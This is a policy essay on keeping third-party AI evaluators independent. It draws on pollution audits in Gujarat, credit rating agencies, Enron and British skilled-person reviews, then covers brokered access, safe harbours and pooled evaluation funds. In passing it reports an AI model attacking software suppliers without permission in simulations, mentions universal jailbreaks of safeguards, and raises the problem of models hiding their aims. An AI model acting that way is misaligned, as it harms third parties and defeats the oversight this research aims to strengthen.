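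Two findings hint at the separate effects. Reported pollution in the reformed system jumped at the start of the second year, just when accuracy began to affect pay. Audit firms whose work had recently been checked also became more accurate at plants in the old system, probably because they realised that checks could happen there too. The lottery didn't determine either of these changes, so they are weaker evidence than the main result, but they suggest that checking and rewarding accuracy mattered as well as the source of the money. The Gujarat results are evidence for a pooled fund with assigned auditors and repeat checks, rather than for a pooled fund alone.

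Gujarat adopted only part of the package. According to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief by 3ie, which helped fund the experiment, the board's leaders approved the reforms in 2012 but had to wait until 2015 for the court's consent. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* describes how software now assigns the auditors at random, so that neither auditors nor officials have any say in who audits which plant. Plants pay a fixed fee. But in 2019 the board was still reviewing the auditors' reports itself and had not introduced the on-site checks. A former official told 3ie that the board had adopted the suggestions that were feasible and left the rest for later.

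The missing part is the one most likely to catch a false report, and the experiment never tested the other parts without it. Two other Indian states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, considered versions of the scheme but adopted neither assignment nor fixed fees. In 2019 their plants were still certifying their own compliance.

### Credit ratings before 2008

A credit rating agency grades debt by how likely the borrower is to repay it, from AAA for the safest down to D. The issuer, the company or bank selling the debt, usually chooses and pays the agency. From 1975, US regulators also used ratings in their rules, for example to decide how much capital a securities dealer needed to cover losses. An issuer was therefore buying an opinion that affected whether investors were allowed or willing to hold its debt.

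In the years before the 2008 crisis, banks bundled risky home loans into securities and needed high ratings to sell them. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Credit Rating Agencies* (2024), private issues of mortgage-backed securities grew from $126 billion in 2000 to $1.145 trillion in 2006, and by early 2007 ratings of such complex products reportedly brought in 53% of the revenue of Moody's, one of the three dominant agencies. Kalkar and colleagues, who warn against the same arrangement for AI, note that a bank that couldn't get an AAA rating from one agency would go to another. The agencies later downgraded many of the securities they had rated AAA, often to below the grade considered safe enough for cautious investors.

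The fees cannot fully explain the faulty mortgage ratings, because companies also paid for the ratings on their ordinary bonds, and those reportedly held up much better. The mortgage products were newer and more complicated, and the agencies' models left out periods when house prices had fallen. The agencies were short of staff, and some of the underlying loans were fraudulent. Some issuers worked out how the models behaved and designed securities to score well. An agency with no interest in pleasing its clients could have made many of the same mistakes, since plenty of respected observers also expected house prices to keep rising.

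Two studies that Duflo and colleagues cite come closer to isolating the effect of the fees. Griffin and Tang compared the business-oriented team that issued ratings at one agency with the team that monitored those ratings afterwards. The monitors were more accurate, and the size of the gap between the teams predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies from an agency that charged issuers and one that charged investors. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. Neither study had a lottery like Gujarat's, but a shared mistake about house prices would not easily explain their results.

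Charging investors for credit ratings might only change the direction of the pressure on rating agencies. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, asked about this in a 2011 request for evidence, *Solicitation of Comment to Assist in Study on Assigned Credit Ratings*. Some investors are allowed to hold only highly rated debt, so they have reason to want generous ratings. Others have bet that a security's price will fall and would profit from a harsh rating.

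### The board that never assigned a rating

In May 2010 the US Senate voted to stop issuers of these complex products from choosing which agency gave the first rating. Under its plan, an issuer would ask a new board for a rating, and the board would pick a qualified agency, perhaps by lottery or rotation. The board could not ask which agency the issuer preferred. Investors' representatives would hold most of the board's seats, with at least one seat each for issuers, rating agencies and an independent member. The board would also review each agency's performance every year and could send more work to those that did well. Issuers would still pay, and the agencies would set their own fees unless the board decided to regulate them.

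Congress weakened the plan in the final law, the Dodd-Frank Act. Section 939F, as it stands in the U.S. Code (2010), required the SEC to study the idea for up to two years and then set up an assignment system, using the Senate's version unless it found a better one. But the SEC had to set up a system only "as the Commission determines is necessary or appropriate in the public interest", which left it free not to create one.

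The SEC's staff finished the study in December 2012. The study compared an assignment system with changes to an existing scheme for encouraging ratings that issuers had not requested, and with other ways of paying agencies. According to the law firm Orrick, the staff recommended a roundtable as the next step. The SEC's *Credit Ratings Roundtable* records that the commission held it on 14 May 2013. No rule followed, and in April 2024 the Congressional Research Service still reported that issuers typically paid the agencies.

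A serious flaw in the plan was that issuers could still have bought more ratings after receiving the assigned one. A bank whose assigned agency gave a security an A could have bought an AAA elsewhere and shown investors both. The SEC's staff thought that issuers might keep shopping for ratings, although investors might have learned to trust only the assigned one. The board would also have had few agencies to choose from. Eight were registered to rate these products, but the SEC estimated that the largest three had issued about 94% of the outstanding ratings. A lottery would have either kept the work among those three or sent much of it to agencies with little experience.

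The response to another part of Dodd-Frank showed how much power such a small group can have. The act made agencies legally liable, as accountants are, for misstatements when their ratings appeared in an issuer's official documents. The three large agencies responded by refusing to let issuers of asset-backed securities include their ratings. This threatened to shut down the market, so the SEC told issuers it would not enforce the requirement to include them. The Congressional Research Service reported in 2024 that the exemption was still in effect.

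### Andersen, Enron and the sale of other services

Arthur Andersen, one of the world's five largest accounting firms, audited the energy company Enron and also sold it consulting. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. Enron was hiding debts and losses in off-balance-sheet partnerships, and it went bankrupt in December 2001. Tech Policy Press says Andersen ignored problems to keep a valuable client. That is the usual interpretation and probably a fair one, although we can't know whether Andersen would have acted differently without the consulting fees.

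The $52 million in fees that Enron paid Andersen was less than 1% of the firm's worldwide revenue, well below a fee threshold of 10% or 15%. But Andersen's Houston office and the career of the partner in charge of the audit depended on Enron far more than the firm as a whole did. Andersen also had a valuable reputation to lose, and it lost it. The firm collapsed in 2002 after a conviction for obstructing justice, which the Supreme Court overturned three years later. The prospect of ruin may deter a firm's owners but have little effect on the few people who decide what goes into one report.

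Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which banned auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit, including bookkeeping, valuations and the design of financial information systems. The act also moved the choice of auditor from a company's managers, whose figures are being audited, to a committee of its board, and created a new body to oversee auditors. The company still chooses and pays its auditor, but the auditor has less other business with it to lose. As in Gujarat, several reforms were introduced together, so it is hard to say how much the ban itself improved audits.

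### Changing the auditor every few years

Compulsory rotation makes a company replace its audit firm after a fixed period. This limits how much future work an auditor can hope for from one client, and means a new firm will eventually look at the old one's judgements. Three former SEC chairmen supported the idea during the debate over Sarbanes-Oxley, but Congress required only that the lead audit partner change every five years. Britain requires listed companies to change firms eventually.

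The main cost of changing auditors is that the new one has to learn the client's business. When the General Accounting Office, which investigates for Congress, surveyed the largest US accounting firms in 2003, nearly all expected a first-year audit to cost over 20% more than a later one. Many also thought a new auditor was more likely to miss something. The firms had an interest in keeping their clients, so they may have exaggerated the cost, but their reasoning is sound. If the first year costs an extra 20% of the usual fee, changing auditors every ten years adds 2% to the average yearly bill, while changing every three years adds nearly 7%. Duflo and colleagues accept that assignments should probably last longer than a year where auditors have a lot to learn.

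The Gujarat experiment also shows that rotation alone may achieve little. The state's old system already made audit firms leave a plant after three years in a row, yet auditors still falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. Plants also chose their next auditor, so a firm known for leniency could easily replace a client it lost.

### How far the lessons carry over to AI

Gujarat had hundreds of plants, dozens of audit firms, standard instruments, a legal limit and a regulator that could cut off a plant's electricity. Frontier AI has none of these in the same form.

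Random assignment can reduce the pressure to be lenient even when there are few developers. An evaluator will soon be assigned the same developer again, but leniency won't make that more likely if its findings don't affect the draw. However, a lottery controls only the assignments. With so few developers, each remains important to an evaluator as a source of research access, free credits or jobs. Small numbers also make dishonesty harder to detect. The researchers in Gujarat could see auditors' readings clustering just below the limit because they had hundreds of them, whereas a developer may release only a few major models in a year.

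The shortage of evaluators is a bigger obstacle. Suppose six organisations can test whether a model would help someone make a pathogen. If two must withdraw because of conflicts such as shares or recent jobs, and two more are busy, the lottery can choose from only two. A developer could guess who was coming and cultivate both. If a law made a model's release depend on an evaluation, evaluators could also refuse legal responsibility for their findings, as the rating agencies did. With so few qualified evaluators, the government might then have to give way or hold up every release. Training more evaluators would therefore protect a broker's independence as much as careful rules about the draw.

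Repeat checks are harder to use in AI evaluation because its methods are unsettled. Two honest technicians who measure the same chimney in the same fortnight should get similar numbers, but two honest evaluators may get very different results from the same model if they use different harnesses or budgets. A broker that paid evaluators for agreeing with a second team would encourage them to copy the usual approach and would penalise anyone who found a danger that others had missed. It could still ask a second team to rerun the original tests on the same version of the model and rescore the records. This would catch invented or selectively reported results, but it would not reveal flaws in the tests themselves, like those in the rating agencies' models.

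Kalkar and colleagues suggest separating questions that evaluators can already answer reliably from those for which no sound method exists, and requiring evaluators to disclose when they face the second kind. Repeat checks could begin with the first group, but it may leave out some of the most serious questions, such as whether a model is hiding its aims.

There is also no agreed standard for a model to pass or fail. In Gujarat, a report was false if it put a plant under the limit when the plant was over it. An evaluator who calls a model's risk "low" is making a judgement that others can dispute but can't easily prove false. Kalkar and colleagues note that American states and the federal government have yet to settle or harmonise the criteria for such assessments. Until they do, a broker can check whether evaluators ran the tests they promised and reported all the results, but it will struggle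 to show that a conclusion was too favourable. A developer will also have less to fear from an honest report than Gujarat's dirtiest plants did, unless a regulator or the developer's customers are prepared to act on it.

The restriction on selling other services would be easier to apply to AI, because it requires no agreed test or pass mark. US rules already bar auditors from most direct business partnerships with the companies they audit. A similar rule for AI would probably prevent Accenture from evaluating Anthropic for as long as the two run a joint business selling Claude. That would exclude one of the few large firms that have agreed to do this work.

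## Public bodies and trusted intermediaries that arrange access

OpenAI loses very little by refusing to give an evaluator with twenty staff access to an unreleased model. A government institute that already tests such models might have a better chance of getting access. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, a memo by Lara Thurnherr, Robert Trager and colleagues for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, suggests that institutes could negotiate on evaluators' behalf. Regulators do similar work in other fields. In the European Union they help researchers get data from social media companies, and in Britain they can choose who examines a bank.

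### The Oxford proposal

The memo is mostly about who should write the tests for AI models, but it also lists about a dozen ways to build a market of outside evaluators. One paragraph of that list covers brokering, in which an AI security institute or another public body would negotiate adequate access to models for an evaluator. The public body would also see the contracts between evaluators and developers, and could judge whether the evaluators' work covered the right risks.

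The memo suggests brokering for risks that would harm people outside the company, such as the use of a model to cause a catastrophe. Developers have the least reason to search for these risks themselves, so a public body has a stronger case for intervening.

Seeing the contracts may be the most useful part of the idea. Each evaluator knows only its own terms, but an institute that had read ten contracts would notice if one developer never supplied a model without its safeguards, or if eight evaluators were testing hacking skills and nobody was testing virology. It could also tell a new evaluator what terms others had obtained. The memo warns that small evaluators who are unsure of their legal liability may feel pressure to sign exploitative contracts, and suggests that institutes could take on some of that liability in the early years.

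The memo also says that brokering could make evaluators less financially dependent on developers, but it doesn't explain how. An evaluator still has to pay its staff when an institute negotiates its access. Perhaps the idea is that some evaluators accept a developer's contract mainly because it is the only way to see the model, and could do the same work on a grant if an institute arranged the access. But somebody would have to provide the grant, and the memo treats grants as a separate measure.

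Suppose the $5 million of future work in the earlier leniency example is $3 million in fees and $2 million worth of access. If an institute guaranteed the access whatever the evaluator found, leniency would still pay, because it would raise the evaluator's expected income by 0.4 × $3 million, or $1.2 million, against an expected penalty of $0.5 million. For an evaluator that takes no fees, the same guarantee would remove the whole gain. Brokering would therefore do most to reduce the incentive for leniency among evaluators like METR, which already refuse developers' money.

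### From request to report

Nobody has yet run this arrangement for frontier models, but its main steps are fairly easy to work out. Suppose a group of virologists wants to know whether an unreleased model could help a novice make a pathogen.

1. The virologists tell the institute what they want to find out, how they would test it and what access they need. In this case they need a version of the model without its safeguards, and enough computing to run long trials.
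2. The institute checks their competence, security and conflicts of interest. It also checks whether another team is already doing the same work.
3. The institute negotiates with the developer over the version of the model, the dates, the level of access and the treatment of secrets.
4. The virologists and the developer sign a contract. The institute reads it first and keeps a copy.
5. The virologists run their tests. If the developer delivers the model late or supplies a weaker version, the institute takes up the complaint.
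6. The virologists send their draft to the developer and the institute at the same time. The developer points out errors and secrets, and the institute can compare the final report with the draft to see what changed.

The negotiation in the third step would go faster if everyone used the same terms. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, recommends a shared vocabulary for levels of access. With black-box access, an evaluator sees only a model's inputs and outputs. White-box access also reveals the model's inner workings, and grey-box access lies in between.

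The arrangement is most likely to fail at the third step, because a developer with no legal duty to cooperate can refuse. The institute could still encourage cooperation by sparing the developer from vetting every applicant itself and reassuring it that outsiders would handle secrets properly. It could also publish a list of the requests each developer had refused.

### When the government should test for itself

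A public body can arrange access for others, do the testing itself, or appoint someone to do it. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares nine auditing regimes to see when governments get more involved. Eight were American and covered aircraft, medical software, radio devices, company accounts, financial securities, and cybersecurity at nuclear plants, power grids and defence contractors. The ninth was the EU's regime for large online platforms.

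They divided each audit into three stages: developing the method, collecting the evidence and judging it. In aviation, public bodies are heavily involved in all three. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and a public body checks the auditors. Governments tended to do more where the possible harm to outsiders was severe, the risks were poorly understood, checking a company's claims was expensive and the information was sensitive. They also did more where a few companies dominated the market, partly because there were fewer audits to do.

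Stein and colleagues scored each industry from 1 to 3 on these and a few other factors. Nuclear cybersecurity averaged 2.66 and aviation 2.43, while accounting and radio devices each averaged 1.43. The researchers put advanced AI between 1.7 and 2.86, a range that includes six of the nine industries. Most of the disagreement is about how dangerous AI is, which the scores can't settle. The study describes what governments do but doesn't show what works, because nine cases are too few to establish cause and effect and the researchers did not measure how good the audits were.

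Even so, their advice for AI seems sensible. They want public bodies to take part directly in grey-box and white-box tests for the most serious dangers, where an attacker might learn something from the results. Private auditors under public supervision could handle computer security, company governance and simple black-box tests.

A third option, between those two, is for the public body to appoint an auditor. Stein and colleagues argue that an auditor has reason to be careful if a public body, rather than the company, decides whether to hire it again. They admit that appointed auditors often have conflicts of their own, for instance because they also sell consulting. The Oxford memo adapts Stein and colleagues' framework but does not say who would choose the evaluator.

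Direct testing needs many more people than brokering. Stein and colleagues estimated that a country like the US would need hundreds of staff, with up to a dozen auditors on a single threat. They scaled the staff numbers of existing regulators to the size of the American generative AI industry, which they put at $25 billion in 2024. The method is crude, giving 100 to 200 people when based on medical devices and 1,250 to 2,000 when based on nuclear cybersecurity, where the regulator has about 40 staff.

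Brundage and colleagues doubt that most governments could hire and retain enough experts, or keep up with new models. They also see an advantage in having private firms do most audits under public rules, because this arrangement stops any one institution from controlling all AI oversight. A broker fits their view fairly well, since it combines the government's authority with outside expertise.

### Vetted researchers and online platforms

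EU law already provides a broker for access to company data. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act (2022) covers online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These companies hold data that researchers need to study how their services spread illegal content or affect elections and mental health. Each member state has a regulator called a Digital Services Coordinator, and the one in the country where the platform is established decides who gets the data. For many of the largest platforms, that country is Ireland.

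A researcher applies either to the coordinator in the platform's country or to the one in her own, which makes a first assessment and forwards the application to the other. She must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose who funds the work and show that she can keep the data safe. She must also explain why she needs the data she requests to study a risk to society or the platform's attempts to reduce one, and promise to publish her results free of charge.

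If the coordinator approves, it sends the platform a formal request. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes, which it can do only if it doesn't have the data or if handing them over would seriously endanger its security or confidential information such as trade secrets. When it does, it must suggest another way to meet the request. The coordinator then has 15 days to decide. A platform that breaks the act's rules can be fined up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

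Several features of the scheme would suit AI. The researcher chooses the question, the regulator rather than the platform decides whether she is qualified, and the platform has to offer an alternative if it objects. Researchers don't need the platform's goodwill to be approved again. But neither the platform nor the coordinator pays for the research, so a good researcher without a grant can't benefit from the scheme.

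Timing would be a bigger problem. An objection and the reply to it can take a month, on top of the time needed to assess the application. That may be tolerable for a study of last year's election, but a developer may give evaluators less than a month with a new model before releasing it. A broker for AI would therefore have to approve evaluators and settle standard terms before any particular model was ready. Some safeguards would also need to change, because a platform can hand over a fixed set of data, but an evaluator of an AI model needs to keep running it, often at the developer's expense.

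### Skilled persons in British finance

British financial regulators can go further and order an outside examination that the company must pay for. Under section 166 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) can demand a report on a company from a "skilled person", usually an accounting, law or consulting firm.

When the FCA has a concern, for example that a bank's checks against money laundering are weak, it writes down the questions it wants answered and the deadline. It can then let the bank hire a reviewer, subject to the FCA's approval. Since 2013, it has also been able to hire the reviewer itself. It keeps a panel of firms it has already vetted for different kinds of work. The bank pays in both cases. If the FCA hires the reviewer, it recovers the cost from the bank as a fee.

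The bank and its suppliers must give the reviewer reasonable help. If the bank signs the contract, the FCA's rules require terms that let the reviewer talk to the FCA directly. The bank normally sees a draft so it can correct factual mistakes, but the final report goes to the regulator, which can use it to order changes or open an investigation.

Under this arrangement, a company can pay a reviewer without gaining much control over it. If the FCA picks reviewers, a reviewer that wants more of this work has to satisfy the FCA. Many reviewers still have a reason to please banks, because they hope to sell them other services. That pressure is weaker when the regulator checks for such conflicts before appointing anyone.

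| | Who chooses the outsider | Who pays | Can the company refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford proposal | Left open | Left open | Yes, unless a law forbids it |
| EU platform data | Researchers apply and the regulator vets them | The researchers' own funders | Only on two grounds |
| Skilled person | The regulator, or the firm with its approval | The firm | No |

A skilled person would have been useful after the Hugging Face incident, because the scope that METR and Redwood Research agreed with OpenAI left out how the models' behaviour arose in training. A regulator with the FCA's powers could have put that question in the terms of reference and made OpenAI answer it.

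The British system is much less attractive as a way to inform the public, because skilled person reports are normally confidential. After one review examined how the Royal Bank of Scotland had treated struggling small businesses, the FCA published only a summary. A parliamentary committee released the full report in February 2018, more than a year after the FCA had received it.

### Researchers who work uninvited

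Some evaluators want to test publicly available models through ordinary accounts. They don't want an introduction to the developer, only assurance that it won't ban or sue them. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) argued in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that companies' terms of service made bans and lawsuits a real risk. The terms that prohibit criminals from bypassing a model's safeguards also prohibit researchers from testing whether those safeguards work.

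Longpre and colleagues knew of researchers who had lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and, most often, Midjourney. Without warning or explanation, Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether images from its generator plagiarised other people's work. Replacing accounts cost hundreds of dollars. They also reported that some researchers chose milder topics or shared their findings only with friends because they didn't know what a company would tolerate. This evidence came from informal conversations among people already in the field, so it can't show how common any of this was, and it leaves out anyone who was too worried to start.

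They proposed that developers make two promises. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would not sue researchers who acted in good faith and followed its rules for reporting flaws, such as reporting them promptly and keeping the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. The company could not be the sole judge of good faith. Under a technical safe harbour, the company would try not to suspend these researchers' accounts, and would give them a fair appeal if it did. The promises would protect researchers from civil lawsuits but not from criminal prosecution, which matters for tests that might produce illegal images.

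The technical promise is harder to keep, because a researcher and a criminal may type the same request. Longpre and colleagues suggested that trusted bodies, such as universities or non-profits, tell them apart. Each institution would approve researchers and give them access through its own key, a code that identifies the account to the company. The company could trace any misuse to that key, and the institution would be responsible for the misuse. The University of Michigan has played a similar role for researchers who use Meta's social media data.

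This is brokering on a small scale, and its weakness, as in larger schemes, is that a company could choose only a few friendly universities and leave out its critics. The researchers therefore wanted the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, a US programme that shares computing and data with researchers, to help choose the partners. For companies that would not give up control over access, they proposed a public appeals process with clear criteria and, ideally, an independent reviewer.

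Companies have adopted only part of this. After reading an early draft, OpenAI extended its safe harbour to research on model vulnerabilities and academic research on model safety, though its limits remained unclear. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting the idea in March 2024. But Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), a policy brief by some of the same researchers, found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection.

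Developers have been more willing to pay people to find particular flaws. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), OpenAI offered rewards in April 2026 for "universal jailbreaks", single methods that defeat all of a model's safeguards against biological misuse. Such rewards may well attract skilled people, but the company decides which flaws they look for. A safe harbour would protect people looking for problems the company had not thought of or didn't want to discuss.

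### What government institutes do now

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) mostly tests models itself. In November 2024, AISI and its American counterpart published a joint pre-release test of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In September 2026, AISI reported that, in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attacked software suppliers without permission more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

AISI also funds outside work. It announced a bounty for new tests in November 2024. Contracts Finder (2025), the government's register of contracts, records a £2.3 million contract for running a fund to buy evaluations between October 2024 and March 2025. Rethink Priorities UK holds a £5 million contract to help AISI study models' ability to hack and to act on their own, according to Stotles' *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities*. Government Technology's *New Challenge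 Fund launched for AI security research* describes a separate £5 million programme that offers grants of up to £200,000.

AISI used the evaluation fund to buy tests for its own collection. It can therefore run an outsider's test on an unreleased model without giving the outsider access. This limited form of brokering lets the developer deal with one trusted body and lets AISI keep the questions secret. But the test's designer can't follow up a strange result, and AISI decides whether to run the test. There is little sign that AISI regularly negotiates access for outsiders who want to do their own work and reach their own conclusions.

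The American institute, CAISI, also concentrates on its own tests. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that it signed agreements in May 2026 to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Its parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, started a programme in July that is slightly closer to brokering. Developers can volunteer a model for testing on unseen data in a closed environment, according to ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* (2026). The first tasks involve image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety, which is very different from testing whether a model would deceive its developer.

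The White House has also begun to press developers to hire external auditors. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, have promised the White House that they will each hire one by 31 December 2026, as Stan reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026). The promise is voluntary, sets no date for finishing an audit, and leaves the hiring to the companies.

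The EU's AI Office, part of the European Commission, has the strongest legal position. Article 92 of the AI Act lets it evaluate a general-purpose model if a company's own information is not enough to show compliance, or if it needs to investigate an EU-wide risk. The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the evaluation, demand access to the model, including its source code, and fine a company that refuses. These powers, which took effect in August 2026, resemble the FCA's more than the Oxford proposal, because the experts work for the Commission and answer its questions. Article 92 gives evaluators no right to request access for their own studies, so they would still have to approach the developer.

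### Objections to a government broker

AISI has no more right to demand access to a model than the evaluators it might represent. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before models' release, but point out that it relies on developers' goodwill. Even cooperative developers don't always give it enough time. When AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it found a universal jailbreak in six hours. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but AISI could not properly test the final safeguards, as Transformer reported. A broker could ask for a second test in every contract, but developers could refuse.

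Goodwill can also disappear for reasons unrelated to the evaluator. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until American officials had reviewed them (Stan, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, 2026). According to Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026), Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month. By 11 October the Trump administration had dropped the request, according to a Telegraph story summarised in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

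The interruption was short, but it would have been long enough for an evaluator to miss a release. If ten evaluators had relied on AISI for access, all ten might have lost it at once. Evaluators should keep their own agreements with developers where they can and use the broker for what they can't get alone. A legal right to access, like the one in the Digital Services Act, would help more, although a British law might be hard to enforce against an American company obeying its own government.

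CAISI's experience is a stronger warning about political pressure. The government has recently renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. In November 2026 ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, an Associated Press report, cited two former officials who said that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. The centre had no permanent head at the time. It had hired a director in April and fired him within days, and his replacement had resigned after a few months. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the centre's duties, including its agreements with developers, are not set out in law, so a new administration could easily change them.

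Being closer to the White House might bring the centre more attention and money, as some people hope. But an evaluator would have reason to worry about a broker whose superiors could want a favoured company to look good or a disliked one to look bad.

One response is to keep the broker outside the normal chain of command. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal body that would accredit private auditors and assign them to audits. It cites recent Supreme Court decisions that weakened the independence of federal agencies as one reason to have private auditors do the technical work. But the clearinghouse itself would still be federal, and a president who could pressure CAISI could probably pressure it too. Spreading the work among many auditors would make interference harder to hide. An earlier Federation proposal,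 *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda*, recommends a federally funded research centre that could hire on terms closer to industry's. That would help with recruitment more than with political independence, because the Commerce Department would still be its main customer.

A government that cannot afford a large testing institute could still afford a team to broker access. CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget. At $200,000 per expert, that would pay for 50 experts and no computing, far fewer than the hundreds Stein and colleagues recommend. A brokering team would need lawyers, security staff and a few people who understand the tests, perhaps a dozen in all.

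The concern about secrecy is harder to dismiss. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the government implemented a new executive order. In November the centre was still not publishing its research. If the broker also controlled what outside evaluators published, the public might learn less than it does now, when METR can publish its own criticisms. A broker doesn't need that control to do its job. It could negotiate access on terms that let the evaluator publish freely, and report each year how many requests it made, how many the developers refused and how long the others took.

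An institute that both tests models and arranges access for others would also have a conflict of interest. AISI depends on developers for early access to models, so it might fear losing some goodwill if it pressed Anthropic hard on behalf of a small non-profit, and it could be tempted to accept the first refusal. It might also be slow to help an evaluator whose work could show that its own tests had missed something. But its testers know what access an evaluation needs and can recognise a poor excuse for refusing it, which a new body would take years to learn. AISI could keep most of that advantage by giving the negotiations to a separate team with its own head, who could consult the testers but would not answer to them.

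## Pooled funds that let companies pay but not choose

An evaluator still needs money after a public body has negotiated its access. Developers are the obvious source, since they create the risks and profit from the models. But a developer that pays evaluators directly can reward lenient ones. With a pooled fund, several developers contribute and someone else uses the money to hire evaluators.

### Collecting, assigning and paying

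A pooled fund does three jobs. It collects money, deciding who contributes and how much. It assigns evaluators to particular pieces of work. It also pays the evaluators, deciding when each has earned its fee. A developer can lose control of one of these jobs while keeping control of another.

If developers pay into a shared fund but each still picks its own evaluator, an evaluator that wants more work still has to please the developer. If a committee picks the evaluator but the developer approves the final invoice, the developer can hold up payment for a report it dislikes. If others pick the evaluator and approve payment but contributions are optional, the developer can threaten to stop contributing.

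Assigning evaluators to companies probably matters most, because evaluators then can't hope for repeat business from the companies they evaluate. In Gujarat, polluting plants now pay a fixed fee to auditors that software picks at random.

A fund also handles only money, and developers can offer evaluators other things, such as access. In the earlier example, the evaluator had $3 million of future fees and $2 million worth of access at stake. If a fund took over the fees, the developer would still control the access. Leniency would then be worth 0.4 × $2 million, or $0.8 million, which is more than the expected penalty of $0.5 million. The evaluator would do better by being honest only if both its fees and its access were secure.

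### The AI Assessment Fund

In July 2025, Santeri Koivula and Alejandro Tlaie proposed in Tech Policy Press a fund that developers could set up without waiting for a law. The German inspection association TÜV inspired their proposal. After a steam boiler explosion killed one person at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers, and it grew into the first TÜV.

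The Frontier Model Forum would convene the founding members and provide the initial money. Each developer might then contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI (data centres, chips and other lasting equipment). The top companies' capital spending at the time ranged from $19 billion to $100 billion, so each would owe roughly $10 million to $50 million. Koivula and Tlaie compare this with what large American companies pay for their financial audits. Philanthropists could also contribute.

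Tying contributions to capital spending means the fund grows with the industry, but it divides the bill awkwardly because OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their computing from cloud companies. If Amazon builds a data centre and Anthropic trains a model in it, the capital spending appears in Amazon's accounts. Without a rule for rented computing, some of the companies with the most capable models could pay very little. Basing contributions on all computing, bought or rented, would be fairer, but companies would have to reveal figures they usually keep secret.

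An independent non-profit, advised by industry and civil society, would run the fund and select and pay the evaluators. To qualify, an evaluator would need good internal security and a record in red-teaming, which means attacking a model to find its weaknesses. The fund would also keep a list of approved methods and update it as the technology changed. Evaluators that worked with only one developer would have to stop working with that developer after a set period.

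Koivula and Tlaie also want a protected channel for evaluators to report interference, and sanctions for companies that retaliate. They don't explain who would impose the sanctions. A non-profit funded by voluntary contributions can't fine anyone. It could publish the complaint or expel the company, but an expelled company would no longer have to contribute or undergo the evaluation.

### A compulsory levy with a separate administrator

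Kalkar and colleagues propose a law requiring developers to pay into the fund. They rely on an argument from the economics of safety rules that people who carry on a risky activity usually know the most about its dangers, but may spend too little on understanding or reducing them. The law would require payment in advance, allow enforcement against companies that didn't pay, and specify what happens to unused money and what happens if the fund becomes insolvent.

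An oversight body and a fund administrator would run the system. The oversight body would license evaluators for particular kinds of work, review their work and withdraw licences from those that did it poorly. The fund administrator would collect the money, assign the evaluations and pay for them. The administrator would be part of the oversight body but have its own governors, who could not be developers or evaluators. A publicly accountable body would approve the administrator's budget and fees, and independent auditors would check its accounts each year.

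The fee would depend on how much assessment work a developer was likely to create, based on how many families of models it had, how much it changed them and how complicated they were to assess. This seems fairer than a charge on capital spending, because a company with one simple model wouldn't pay more for owning a larger data centre. But it would give developers a reason to describe a big update as a small one. A sliding scale would keep the fee manageable for smaller companies.

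The administrator would divide the money among five accounts. The largest would presumably pay for the evaluations themselves, though Kalkar and colleagues suggest no percentages. The second, a protected reserve, would pay for repeating evaluations, testing models again and investigating incidents. Documented evidence of risk would trigger this spending, and neither the developers nor the original evaluator could veto it. The third would fund grants for training, reusable methods and new evaluators. The fourth would pay for public reports on overall findings, and the fifth would cover the cost of running the fund.

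To assign an evaluation, the administrator would publish a request for proposals, and evaluators would bid by submitting plans for what to test and how. An independent allocation committee, whose members served fixed terms and stood aside when they had a conflict of interest, would first reject any bid that fell short on method, security, expertise or staffing, and only then compare the prices of the rest. If several evaluators were suitable, the committee could rotate the work or hold a competition. The developer could object to the winner by documenting a conflict of interest or a missing qualification, but couldn't name a replacement.

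The evaluator would receive its fee in stages, for example after collecting the data, handing over evidence that others could inspect, and submitting its final assessment. Its staff would need the right certificates, and it would have to follow its approved plan or justify any changes. It would earn nothing extra for a favourable result or for finding more faults.

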